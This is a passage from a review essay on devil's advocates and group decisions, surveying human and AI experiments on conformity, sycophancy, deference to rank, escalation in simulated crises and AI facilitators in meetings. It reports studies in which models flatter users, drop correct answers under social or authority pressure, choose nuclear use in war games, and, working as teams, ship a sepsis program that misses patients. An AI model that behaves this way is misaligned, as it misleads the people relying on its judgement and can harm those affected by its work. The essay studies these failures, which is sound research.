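The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while an authentic dissenter led them to think more widely.

People may have been unsure what the devil's advocate believed, so Nemeth and colleagues ran a second experiment, published in 2001, with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to believe what he was arguing, one was known to believe the opposite, and one did not reveal his view. This time the researchers counted and rated the solutions that people came up with. An authentic dissenter did better than all three. An objection seems to be less effective when people know it was assigned, even if they also know that the person making it believes it.

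Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". You can't change his mind, and he has no reason to change yours, so the exchange soon becomes practice in defending your position. Another explanation is the problem the Chief Skeptic faced: when someone's job is to object, the fact that he objects is no evidence that you are wrong. People who respond less to assigned dissent may therefore be reasoning quite well, but that doesn't explain why they became more attached to their first view. Perhaps answering an official critic feels like having checked that view. The members of Johnson's inner circle may have felt something similar after hearing out their resident doubters.

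*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with real groups, whereas Nemeth's participants faced arguments from people who were not actually present. The 201 participants were employees and managers from companies and public bodies. In some of the three-person groups, everyone favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether the groups searched mainly for information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent this. Confidence was an important reason, since people who are less sure of themselves have more reason to look at the other side's evidence.

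Assigned dissent can still be useful. In an experiment by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, reported in *Information sampling and group decision making*, an advocacy procedure brought more facts into discussion, both shared and private. *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, suggests this might work because a person whose role is to object can disclose an awkward fact without seeming disloyal. But it concludes that the evidence for devil's advocates is mixed and that they help far less than real dissenters.

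Authentic and contrived dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it, a fair description of American policy in Vietnam. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. The tendency weakened when group members had disagreed beforehand and the group also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps a devil's advocate gives people who already have doubts an opportunity to press them.

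### Whether groups correct hawkish biases

Most of these experiments were about pilots, teachers or business plans. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues came closer to foreign policy in three large experiments, published in 2022, on biases that make individuals more willing to risk conflict. People tend to think worse of a proposal if an adversary made it, to assume that harm was intended, and to gamble in the hope of avoiding a certain loss. Many scholars had hoped that group members would correct these biases in each other.

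Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether one member had the final say or all had an equal voice. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people, and were slightly more likely to end up divided.

The difference between this result and the pilot experiment's can be explained by what the groups lacked. The members choosing a pilot had different facts, and disagreement made them share those facts. If everyone in a group has the same psychological bias, the members have no missing fact to contribute, and ordinary diversity doesn't guarantee that anyone will lean the other way. An adviser without the bias could help, but a language model has learned from human writing and may well share it.

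### From student groups to cabinets

The experiments probably understate the pressure to agree in government, because an official who contradicts a president risks losing influence or a job, whereas a student who contradicts a stranger risks only brief awkwardness. This strengthens the finding that directive leaders narrow discussion. If a stranger trained to sound directive can have this effect, a president presumably can too, even unintentionally.

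Other differences make the laboratory a poorer guide to government. In the pilot experiment, the researchers told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and entered the members of successful groups in a draw for music vouchers. Nobody can assure ministers in a crisis that one option is clearly the best, and they may not all want the same thing, so the experiments reveal little about Allison's bureaucratic politics. Esser also complained that several groupthink studies asked people only to rank a list, such as the items left after a fire on a ship by their value for survival. Governments first have to think of the options, and Kennedy's trouble with the air strike began with how an agency had drawn up that option. A single session also cannot show what happens to a devil's advocate who objects every week for a year. He may become more skilful, or the others may stop listening.

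Nemeth's evidence is the least encouraging for AI advisers. When a leader tells a model to attack a plan, everyone knows that it is following instructions. If people respond as they did to her devil's advocates, the model will find weak assumptions and the group will become better at defending the plan. If the leader instead asks a neutral question before anyone has revealed a preference, the model might disagree without having been told to. Only experiments with AI can show whether people would see this as authentic dissent.

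The work on hidden profiles is more promising because it suggests a job that a model could do without anyone regarding it as a sincere opponent. Before a meeting, the model could ask each adviser separately what they know and which option they prefer. In the example of the eleven facts, it would count seven for A and four for B, and could tell X which four he was missing. X could then check them with Y and Z. If the advisers preferred different options, the model could also tell the group so before the leader spoke. It could not supply a fact that an adviser withheld on purpose, as McCone's deputy did with the telegrams from the Riviera.

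## Tests of whether AI models dissent or conform

A language model that follows a meeting, or reads the papers for one, is exposed to the other participants' views. To test how this affects its judgement, researchers ask the model a question, tell it that others disagree, and ask again. If the second answer moves toward the others' view, the model has conformed. The method comes from Solomon Asch's social psychology experiments of the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer.

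### Asking twice

*Who Has the Final Say?* (Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o conforms to a group, using descriptions of airline pilot applicants from research on hidden profiles. The model saw two candidates at a time, said which was better suited to the job, learned what others preferred, and then made its final choice. Each condition had about 1,200 runs. When GPT-4o was shown no other opinions, it kept its first choice 98.7 per cent of the time. When eight other group members unanimously preferred the other candidate, it switched in 1,134 of 1,135 runs (99.9 per cent). When a single partner disagreed, it switched in 40.2 per cent. It gave up even the candidate it had chosen at least 99 per cent of the time without seeing others' opinions.

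GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first had each model fill in the blank in a sentence such as "the ____ destruction of the rainforest" a hundred times to see which words it favoured. The model then chose from two candidate words and two implausible fillers, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the candidate it chose less often. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured how many percentage points that word gained.

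All six models conformed. With ten other participants, the gain averaged 49 points for words the model had often written itself, and 30 points for words it had never written but that were close in meaning to its favourite. There was no gain for words far in meaning from its favourite. For words the models already used, the gain ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single other participant produced an average gain of 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference.

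Filling in a missing word in ten sentences is very different from debating in a cabinet meeting, and often no answer was clearly right. The results still suggest that a group probably could not persuade these models to choose an absurd option, but could easily move them from one respectable option to another. The choice between a blockade and an air strike was of that kind. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. Government plans often change this way, as the CIA's scheme for Cuba did.

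### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

An adviser who changes his mind when eight colleagues disagree may be reasoning well. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of having picked the better of two candidates, and each colleague, judging independently, picks the better one 60 per cent of the time. If one colleague disagrees, the model's chance of being right falls to 73 per cent, so it should still keep its choice. If eight disagree, the chance falls to about 14 per cent, and it should switch. On these figures, it is defensible for GPT-4o to have switched when the group of eight disagreed, but not to have switched in two-fifths of cases when a single partner did.

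The calculation is valid only if the eight colleagues judged independently, so a useful dissenter would want to know how they reached their view before giving weight to their number.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested what makes models abandon correct answers. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. An unsupported opinion from the user changed some answers. The same claim from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool changed many more, and models followed a source more often when its stated record was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little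 difference.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that a model that endorses a user's false belief is mostly overdoing a useful behavior, which is revising its answers in light of new information. It treats the user's unsupported assertion as stronger evidence than it is.

Sycophancy is hard to cure because reducing it can also make a model less willing to accept good corrections. In a further test, half the questions were ones that the model had initially got wrong and for which the user's suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Much of Opus 5's independence was stubbornness, however, since it accepted suggestions from a credible source only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Instructions to avoid sycophancy also made models less willing to accept a credible source's answer.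 When the researchers disabled the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophancy in each of two small open models, these models too became less responsive to reliable corrections. A model treated in this way might resist a president's hunch but also reject strong evidence, such as the U-2 photographs of missile sites in Cuba.

Other work suggests that models do try to please others, although the finding about the private grader suggests that they don't. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) designed tasks to separate conforming to be accurate from conforming to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of the six models they tested conformed for both kinds of reason. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises this research as showing that conformity rises when the ballot is named instead of secret, when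 the vote will count in a performance review, and when the model will go on working with the same colleagues.

These results suggest that a model can behave as if it had a career to protect, presumably because it learned from the writing of people who have one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* also cites a finding that later training to follow instructions reduced conformity, sharply in two model families and slightly in two others. Some of the tendency therefore seems to come from the text the models were first trained on rather than from human ratings.

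The two sets of results may differ because exam questions, unlike many group votes, have a right answer, or because the researchers tested different models. Whatever the reason, a government can leave names, reviews and future relationships out of the instructions. It can also get the model's own assessment before showing it anyone else's, as Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend.

### Deference to rank and expertise

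Models respond to the title of the person giving an opinion, which matters when that person is a leader. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models questions from American medical licensing exams, with a hint that a certain wrong answer was right. They kept the hint the same but attributed it to people ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Attributing it to the student had almost no effect, while attributing it to the physician reduced the models' accuracy from roughly 60 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent.

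Asking models for their reasoning did not reliably help. In one case, a model correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's bicarbonate would be low, but then deferred to the physician and chose the option the physician had named, which said it would be high. A careful reader of the model's reasoning would at least have noticed the contradiction.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models moved further toward answers labelled as coming from human experts than toward answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong. A model's stated trust is a poor guide to whose answers it will follow. Several older models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) rated human experts more trustworthy than algorithms but bet on the algorithm more often.

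Giving the model a rank of its own also changes how often it defers. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), two identical copies of a small OpenAI model worked together, one as "senior expert and team leader" and the other as "junior trainee", and their rates of deference differed by 35 percentage points. When a stronger model held the senior title, it deferred 37 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent without the title, while its weaker partner deferred about as often as before. An agency could give an AI adviser a senior title to make it defer less, though it would need to check that the adviser had not simply become harder to correct.

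### Digesting other people's advice

Leaders may ask a model to summarise their staff's writing more often than they ask for its own opinion. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models in this role. In one task, models decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, based on the paper, four reviews and the researchers' reply to criticism. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and argued for it. Models followed the vague majority in 20 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Telling them to judge independently and not count votes lowered the average from 48 to 28 per cent.

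The conference may sometimes have been wrong, so Xie and colleagues also checked what each model decided from the paper alone. Compared with those decisions, the majority raised the rate of disagreement with the conference by 17 percentage points on average. The increase was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. A second layer of AI review hardly helped, because in 933 of 944 cases the model making the final decision agreed with the model advising it.

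Models did much better when they could look something up. In a task based on Supreme Court cases, they repeated a planted false statement in only 2.9 per cent of rulings, since the record in front of them contradicted it. But when they reported evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, they kept a witness's claim and dropped both of the limits the witness had placed on it in 20 to 65 per cent of citations, depending on the model. This is worrying because a model summarising the Joint Chiefs' paper, with its "fair" chance of success, might well have reported the verdict and left out the doubt.

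### Current sycophancy scores

Published sycophancy scores vary widely. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects several from earlier work. In one study, some models matched their answers to the user's views in more than 90 per cent of cases. In another, models abandoned their first answer for the user's 58 per cent of the time, and in a third they agreed with users' mistaken claims 64 per cent of the time on average. Rates also depend on language, topic and grammar. Models respond differently to "I believe" and "they believe", so a leader who wants a straight answer could attribute his own view to an unnamed third party, though not to an expert.

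Sycophancy tests measure different things. A model can praise a minister's question and still tell him that the plan will fail. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates this social kind of sycophancy, which need not alter the model's judgement, from the substantive kind, which does. A test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user's claim by whether it is valid, so that it doesn't penalise a model for agreeing with someone who is right. Another good check is to present the same dispute from each side in turn. A model that supports both sides has contradicted itself, so the tester doesn't need to know which side is right. An official could do this with a policy dispute in a few minutes.

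Tests that use one neutral prompt may also understate the risk of sycophancy, according to *SyPS* (2026), which found that sycophancy changes with cues such as a user's confidence, distress or wish for validation. Leaders in a crisis give all three cues.

It is hard to tell whether models are improving, because the tests change along with the models. Opus 5's 21 per cent is better than many of the older figures, but Sonnet 5, from the same company and generation, scored 78 per cent, so a recent model will not necessarily do well. Developers can reduce the problem, at least in the laboratory. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents working as researchers reduced ten measurable faults, including sycophancy, in small open models. Anthropic cautions that its tests are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and it did not check whether the gains would survive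 extensive further training.

### Panels of several models

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56, which suggests that models from different companies often err together. In the experiment with conference reviews, all eight models, from five developers, shifted in the same direction. Swapping the reviews moved 621 decisions toward the new majority and five away from it.

Models can also share an outlook on world affairs. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models from 2024 for advice in 400 scenarios. The models did not differ significantly in how readily they recommended international cooperation, intervention abroad, or balancing against a rising power. They also tended to recommend less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A panel of these models would not have alerted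 an American president to this tendency, because its members shared it.

Correlated errors reduce what a leader can learn from a unanimous panel. Suppose three models are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right more than 98 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that they reach the same verdict for the same reasons in 56 per cent of cases and judge independently in the rest, which gives the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured. The panel will then be unanimous in 79 per cent of cases instead of 52, but a unanimous verdict will be right only 85 per cent of the time, barely better than a single model. When the panel splits two to one, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, so the leader learns very little from whether the panel is unanimous or divided.

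The three models should at least answer separately. If they see one another's answers first, conformity adds to whatever errors they already share.

### When models deliberate together

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared model groups with recorded human groups discussing a well-known logic puzzle. The puzzle shows several cards and a rule, for example that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and asks which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is the cards showing vowels and odd numbers, and most people get it wrong at first. Shao recreated 100 of the human groups with a DeepSeek model, giving each copy the answer that one of the real participants held before the discussion.

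Many human groups had a member who never spoke, which makes full agreement less likely, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 groups in which everyone took part. Of these, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

Agreement among the models did not mean that they were right. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words so that the models could not simply recognise it. In reasoning mode, nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

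When copies in chat mode could not see one another's messages, 26 per cent of groups agreed on the right answer and 5 per cent on a wrong one. When they could, the figures rose to 55 and 32 per cent. Discussion therefore roughly doubled agreement on the right answer and increased agreement on a wrong one more than sixfold. In reasoning mode, the copies agreed in 91 per cent of groups without any contact, so several runs of one model do not make a useful panel.

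Most of the copies also abandoned their assigned belief during the discussion. Only 35 per cent kept it throughout in chat mode, and 17 per cent in reasoning mode. Some of those that changed had found the right answer, but a devil's advocate has to keep objecting after everyone else wants to stop, and a model given that role may quietly drop it. Instructing the models to stay in role reduced the excess agreement, but reminding them of their starting belief at every turn did not reduce it further.

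In a small trial, five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, and the models changed their opinions less than people did. Foreign policy questions resemble that discussion at least as much as they resemble a card puzzle, which limits how far the puzzle results apply to policy.

Groups of models, like groups of people, also struggle with hidden profiles. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025), groups whose members held different facts were right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a single model that had all the facts. A model that gathers facts from human advisers before a meeting would resemble the single model, while several models that each served one department and then conferred would be closer to the groups.

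### Nobody's job

A team can also fail because each member assumes a problem belongs to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude models with teams of nine copies, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below a set limit, but it could not do both.

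Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of sick patients 59 percentage points lower than programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. How well a model behaves when working alone therefore predicts little about how a team of its copies will behave.

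In the sepsis task, team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the fault if they discovered it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Each programmer had done what the manager asked, much like the planners in Allison's organizational process model.

Several remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having the programmers review one another's work, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The last result is some evidence against Janis's first remedy, which was to make every member a critical evaluator. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, helped considerably. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager state the safety requirements in writing.

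Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams were building things, not giving advice. Still, the safety lead had the authority to act on what it found, which Gerber's red team at Central Command lacked. An agency that uses a team of models to prepare options could assign one to check the whole package and let it send the work back.

### Hawkish and dovish models

The models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues did differ significantly on one subject, escalation. Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended force much more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even within the Llama 3.1 family, the small version chose force at a rate 26 percentage points higher than the larger one when given three options. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the models more likely to choose force when the only alternative was to refrain, but it mostly chose to threaten force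 when that was an option. Whoever drafts the list of options therefore influences the model's advice, as the Air Force influenced the advice Kennedy received.

Newer models also differ, in ways that a ranking from dove to hawk would not capture. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game that had no deadline. With a deadline, it became a calculating hawk, prepared to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, and won three-quarters of its games. An agency that tested it only without deadlines would have mistaken it for a dove. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although all sometimes reduced the level of violence. The models were playing leaders who wanted to win, and might be more cautious as advisers. Still, a leader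 who needed to hear the case for a concession, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey, would probably have to ask for it.

The choice of model therefore partly determines the advice, much as the choice of a human adviser does. Models also differ on questions other than war and peace. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that models from four leading companies ranked competing values differently across more than 300,000 test questions.

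A model's leanings are easier to change than a person's. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a simulated crisis with a small open model that had little safety training. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent when they asked it, in fewer than fifty words, to write down some thoughts on de-escalation before it acted, and by 48 per cent when they reduced the randomness of its answers. They tested only one model.

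## Experiments with an AI dissenter in human groups

An AI model that maintains its position under pressure may still have no effect on a meeting, because the people there can ignore it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to put a model into a live discussion, and only a few have tried. Their participants were mostly strangers who typed to one another online about decisions that would not affect them.

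### Objecting to the majority or to another program

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, ran one of the first experiments with an AI dissenter in human groups. They had 120 small groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions and then saw one from RiskComp, a statistical program built for the experiment. The group then discussed the case and decided by majority vote. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data, and in the group task it was right about only 37.5 per cent of them, compared with 62.5 per cent of the other defendants.

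In 96 of the groups, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, acted as devil's advocate. It argued against either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's. A static version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more. An interactive version read each new message and challenged any reason given for the prediction it opposed.

Only the interactive version aimed at RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and only just significant (p = 0.047). The experiment compared four versions with the control groups, so at least one result this strong would turn up roughly one time in six even if none of them worked.

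The improvement also came mostly on the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data. When RiskComp was wrong, no version of the AI dissenter significantly reduced the groups' reliance on it. The language model gave one group the right question to consider, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but the group had no more way to find out than Kennedy had when he questioned the Air Force's estimate.

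When the model argued against the majority, the role closest to what Janis recommended, it had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments were not convincing enough, or that being challenged hurt people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. People may also find it easier to accept that a program is wrong than that they are wrong themselves.

The groups that argued with the interactive devil's advocate against RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' information than the control groups did. A leader who asked them whether the devil's advocate had helped would probably have got the wrong answer. People also lost patience when the devil's advocate repeated itself, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

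### A facilitator that did not know the answer

A model can also have the more modest role of getting people to say what they know. Alsobay (2025) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, giving 281 groups a hidden profile task in which they chose a city for a sporting event. With GPT-4o as facilitator, the least active members participated more and the groups shared more information, but their choices were not significantly better. Human facilitators made no significant difference to the choices either.

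Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success. Their 138 three-person groups each chose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not.

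| Who is looking | Exceptional ratings of A | Exceptional ratings of B | Exceptional ratings of C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

Member 3 would see that A was best after learning both of member 1's private ratings of A. Member 2 would need those two ratings and one more from member 3. The three members talked for at least five minutes and then voted, knowing they would earn a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate.

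In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as facilitator. It received the topics of each member's private ratings, such as teaching or funding, but not the ratings themselves, so it could not identify the best candidate. It wrote to each member privately in half of these groups and sent the same messages to everyone in the other half.

The facilitator could do three things. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by naming the group's current favourite and making the case for a rival. After each new message, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how useful each of these would be at that moment. Its instructions told it to score:

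- a summary higher when people were discussing several topics at once or repeating themselves;
- a nudge higher when someone had been silent for the last eight to ten lines, or had spoken only in generalities;
- devil's advocacy higher when members agreed quickly without objections or a look at the alternatives.

A kind of intervention scored lower if the system had used it recently. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If anyone posted while it was writing, the system discarded the draft and started again. This times dissent more carefully than an instruction to always object, and it addresses one complaint about Chiang's devil's advocate, that it kept objecting for too long.

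Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) agreed on the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent), and the figure was the same whether the messages were private or shared. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the uncertainty range for the odds of success is 1.3 to 5.6 times the odds for unassisted groups.

### More agreement, right and wrong

The experiment doesn't show that AI dissent helped, because Córdova and colleagues tested summaries, nudges and devil's advocacy as a package. Nearly everyone in the assisted groups received a summary. Only 56 per cent of the people with a private facilitator saw a devil's advocate message, compared with 76 per cent of those with a shared one, yet the two versions did equally well. This suggests that dissent was not the main reason the assistance helped, but the evidence is weak because the system sent objections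 mainly to groups that were agreeing too fast, and those groups may have needed more help.

The assisted groups also sent almost 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement with a choice, after allowing for how much they talked. This matters because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. A group that voted two to one for that candidate counted as a failure, so anything that brings holdouts into line can raise the score. The odds ratios they report for unanimous votes imply the following results, out of 46 groups in each condition:

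| Facilitator | Unanimous for the best candidate | Unanimous for a wrong candidate | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private messages | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared messages | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Unanimous mistakes also became more common. Unanimous groups were right 65 per cent of the time without AI assistance and 69 per cent with it. A leader who heard only that the advisers were unanimous would have had hardly any more reason to trust them if they had used the AI.

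The facilitator probably helped groups agree on the best candidate, rather than on just any candidate. Around three-quarters of the additional unanimous groups chose the best candidate, compared with the one in three expected by chance. But some of the divided groups may already have had a majority for that candidate, in which case the model only helped them reach unanimity.

The evidence on how many facts groups shared is also mixed. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, against 1.7 for groups without help. Groups with a private facilitator revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase. In 25 of the 52 assisted groups that succeeded, at most one member had seen enough to identify the best candidate. The other members presumably went along with a colleague who happened to be right.

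Every group was designed to include such a colleague, who favoured the best candidate from the start. In the pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups with such a member did far better than groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite. Janis worried about the second kind of group, and nobody has yet tried this facilitator on it.

To isolate the effect of dissent, researchers would have to give some groups summaries and nudges and give others devil's advocacy as well. If devil's advocacy accounted for half of the package's effect, they would need about 260 groups in each condition, or nearly 1,600 people, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

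Córdova and colleagues got a better result than the GPT-4o experiment did, and they credit a facilitator designed to address three known obstacles: overload, unequal participation and early agreement. They may be right, but they also used a newer model, a different task and smaller groups.

People preferred the shared facilitator, scoring it significantly higher on every question but one of the eight, which asked whether it raised useful alternatives. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". Officials might well feel the same if each of their colleagues were getting confidential prompts from an AI during a meeting.

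### One junior and three seniors

Strangers choosing a professor don't risk offending a boss. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a system for groups in which disagreement does carry a risk. A junior member would write privately to a language model, which would reword the objection and post it as its own. They expected this to make juniors feel safer and help the group think more critically. The idea is attractive in theory for governments, since such a channel might have carried Bowles's objections to the Bay of Pigs past Rusk.

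*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 96 people in South Korea, divided into 24 groups of three seniors and one junior. The researchers told the seniors to protect their company's stability and the junior to make a mark with a bold choice, and they let the seniors decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group held two twenty-minute discussions, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire.

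One of the two discussions had no AI. In the other, GPT-4o posted after every eight messages. In half of the groups it posted only its own counterarguments, phrased as gentle questions. In the other half it also relayed whatever the junior had sent it privately, and it kept posting its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell which were which. Only the junior knew about the private channel.

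The juniors rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7. Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it.

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

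When the AI made its own arguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less like the only one who stood out. When the AI passed on juniors' objections, they felt less safe than with no AI. Seniors' ratings changed much less.

Juniors with the private channel wrote more, about 709 characters on average compared with 578 for juniors without AI, but the difference was not significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Nor did they send more messages. The gain in participation is therefore much less certain than the loss of safety.

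The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. Seniors paid little attention to the model. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This hurt nobody when the counterargument was the model's own, but when it came from a junior, the junior had to watch the seniors brush it aside and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for their point to appear, sometimes in wording they would not have chosen, while keeping up with the open discussion.

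The model also had a credibility problem, because seniors noticed that its position shifted to oppose whatever the group was leaning toward. Mixing a junior's sincere objection in with the model's automatic ones hid who had made it, but also made it look automatic. If Nemeth is right that people respond less to assigned dissent, this disguise took away much of the persuasive force of the junior's view.

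Across the experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preferences. Neither task had a right answer, so this could reflect good judgement or simple deference. But if a group feels better for having heard an objection and then does what its senior members wanted, it uncomfortably resembles Johnson's White House, where the inner circle tolerated dissenters who posed no threat to its policy.

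Two papers report the favourable result for counterarguments, but they almost certainly describe the same 12 groups. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI counterarguments made both juniors and seniors more satisfied. The juniors' average safety rating in that paper, 4.08, and its standard deviation, 2.15, are identical to those of the counterargument groups in the 2026 paper. The later paper therefore doesn't replicate the earlier one, and all the evidence on how juniors react to this kind of counterargument comes from 12 people. The evidence on the relay comes from another 12.

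### When the machines are no longer outnumbered

In all of these experiments, a group had at most one AI voice in its open discussion. A meeting in which every official brings an assistant would be different, and *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers preliminary evidence of how. In the study, 24 players, some human and some AI, played a 40-round game. In each round, random pairs of players saw the same abstract shape and separately described it in a sentence. The more similar their sentences were, the more they earned. Over many rounds, a group can settle on a common description without anyone proposing one.

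Chen and colleagues measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were. The all-human group scored 0.70. Groups of 24 scored 0.75 with 3 AI players, 0.53 with 8, 0.59 with 12 and 0.73 with 18. Agreement was high with a large majority of either people or AI players, but the people described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the mostly AI group listed triangles and squares.

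The AI players had an advantage because they all ran on the same model. They began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so people who wanted to match their partners gradually moved toward the AI players' descriptions. People were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 AI players. People in that group also agreed less with the final description. They had gone along with a consensus they didn't much like, which McCauley calls compliance.

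When Chen and colleagues instructed 8 AI players to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by about 10 per cent, but those players had roughly twice as much influence over the ideas in the final description, relative to their influence over its words. When the players were instructed to accommodate their partners, agreement hardly changed and they lost influence. A model that refuses to compromise can evidently shape a group's result, whether or not it has a good reason to refuse.

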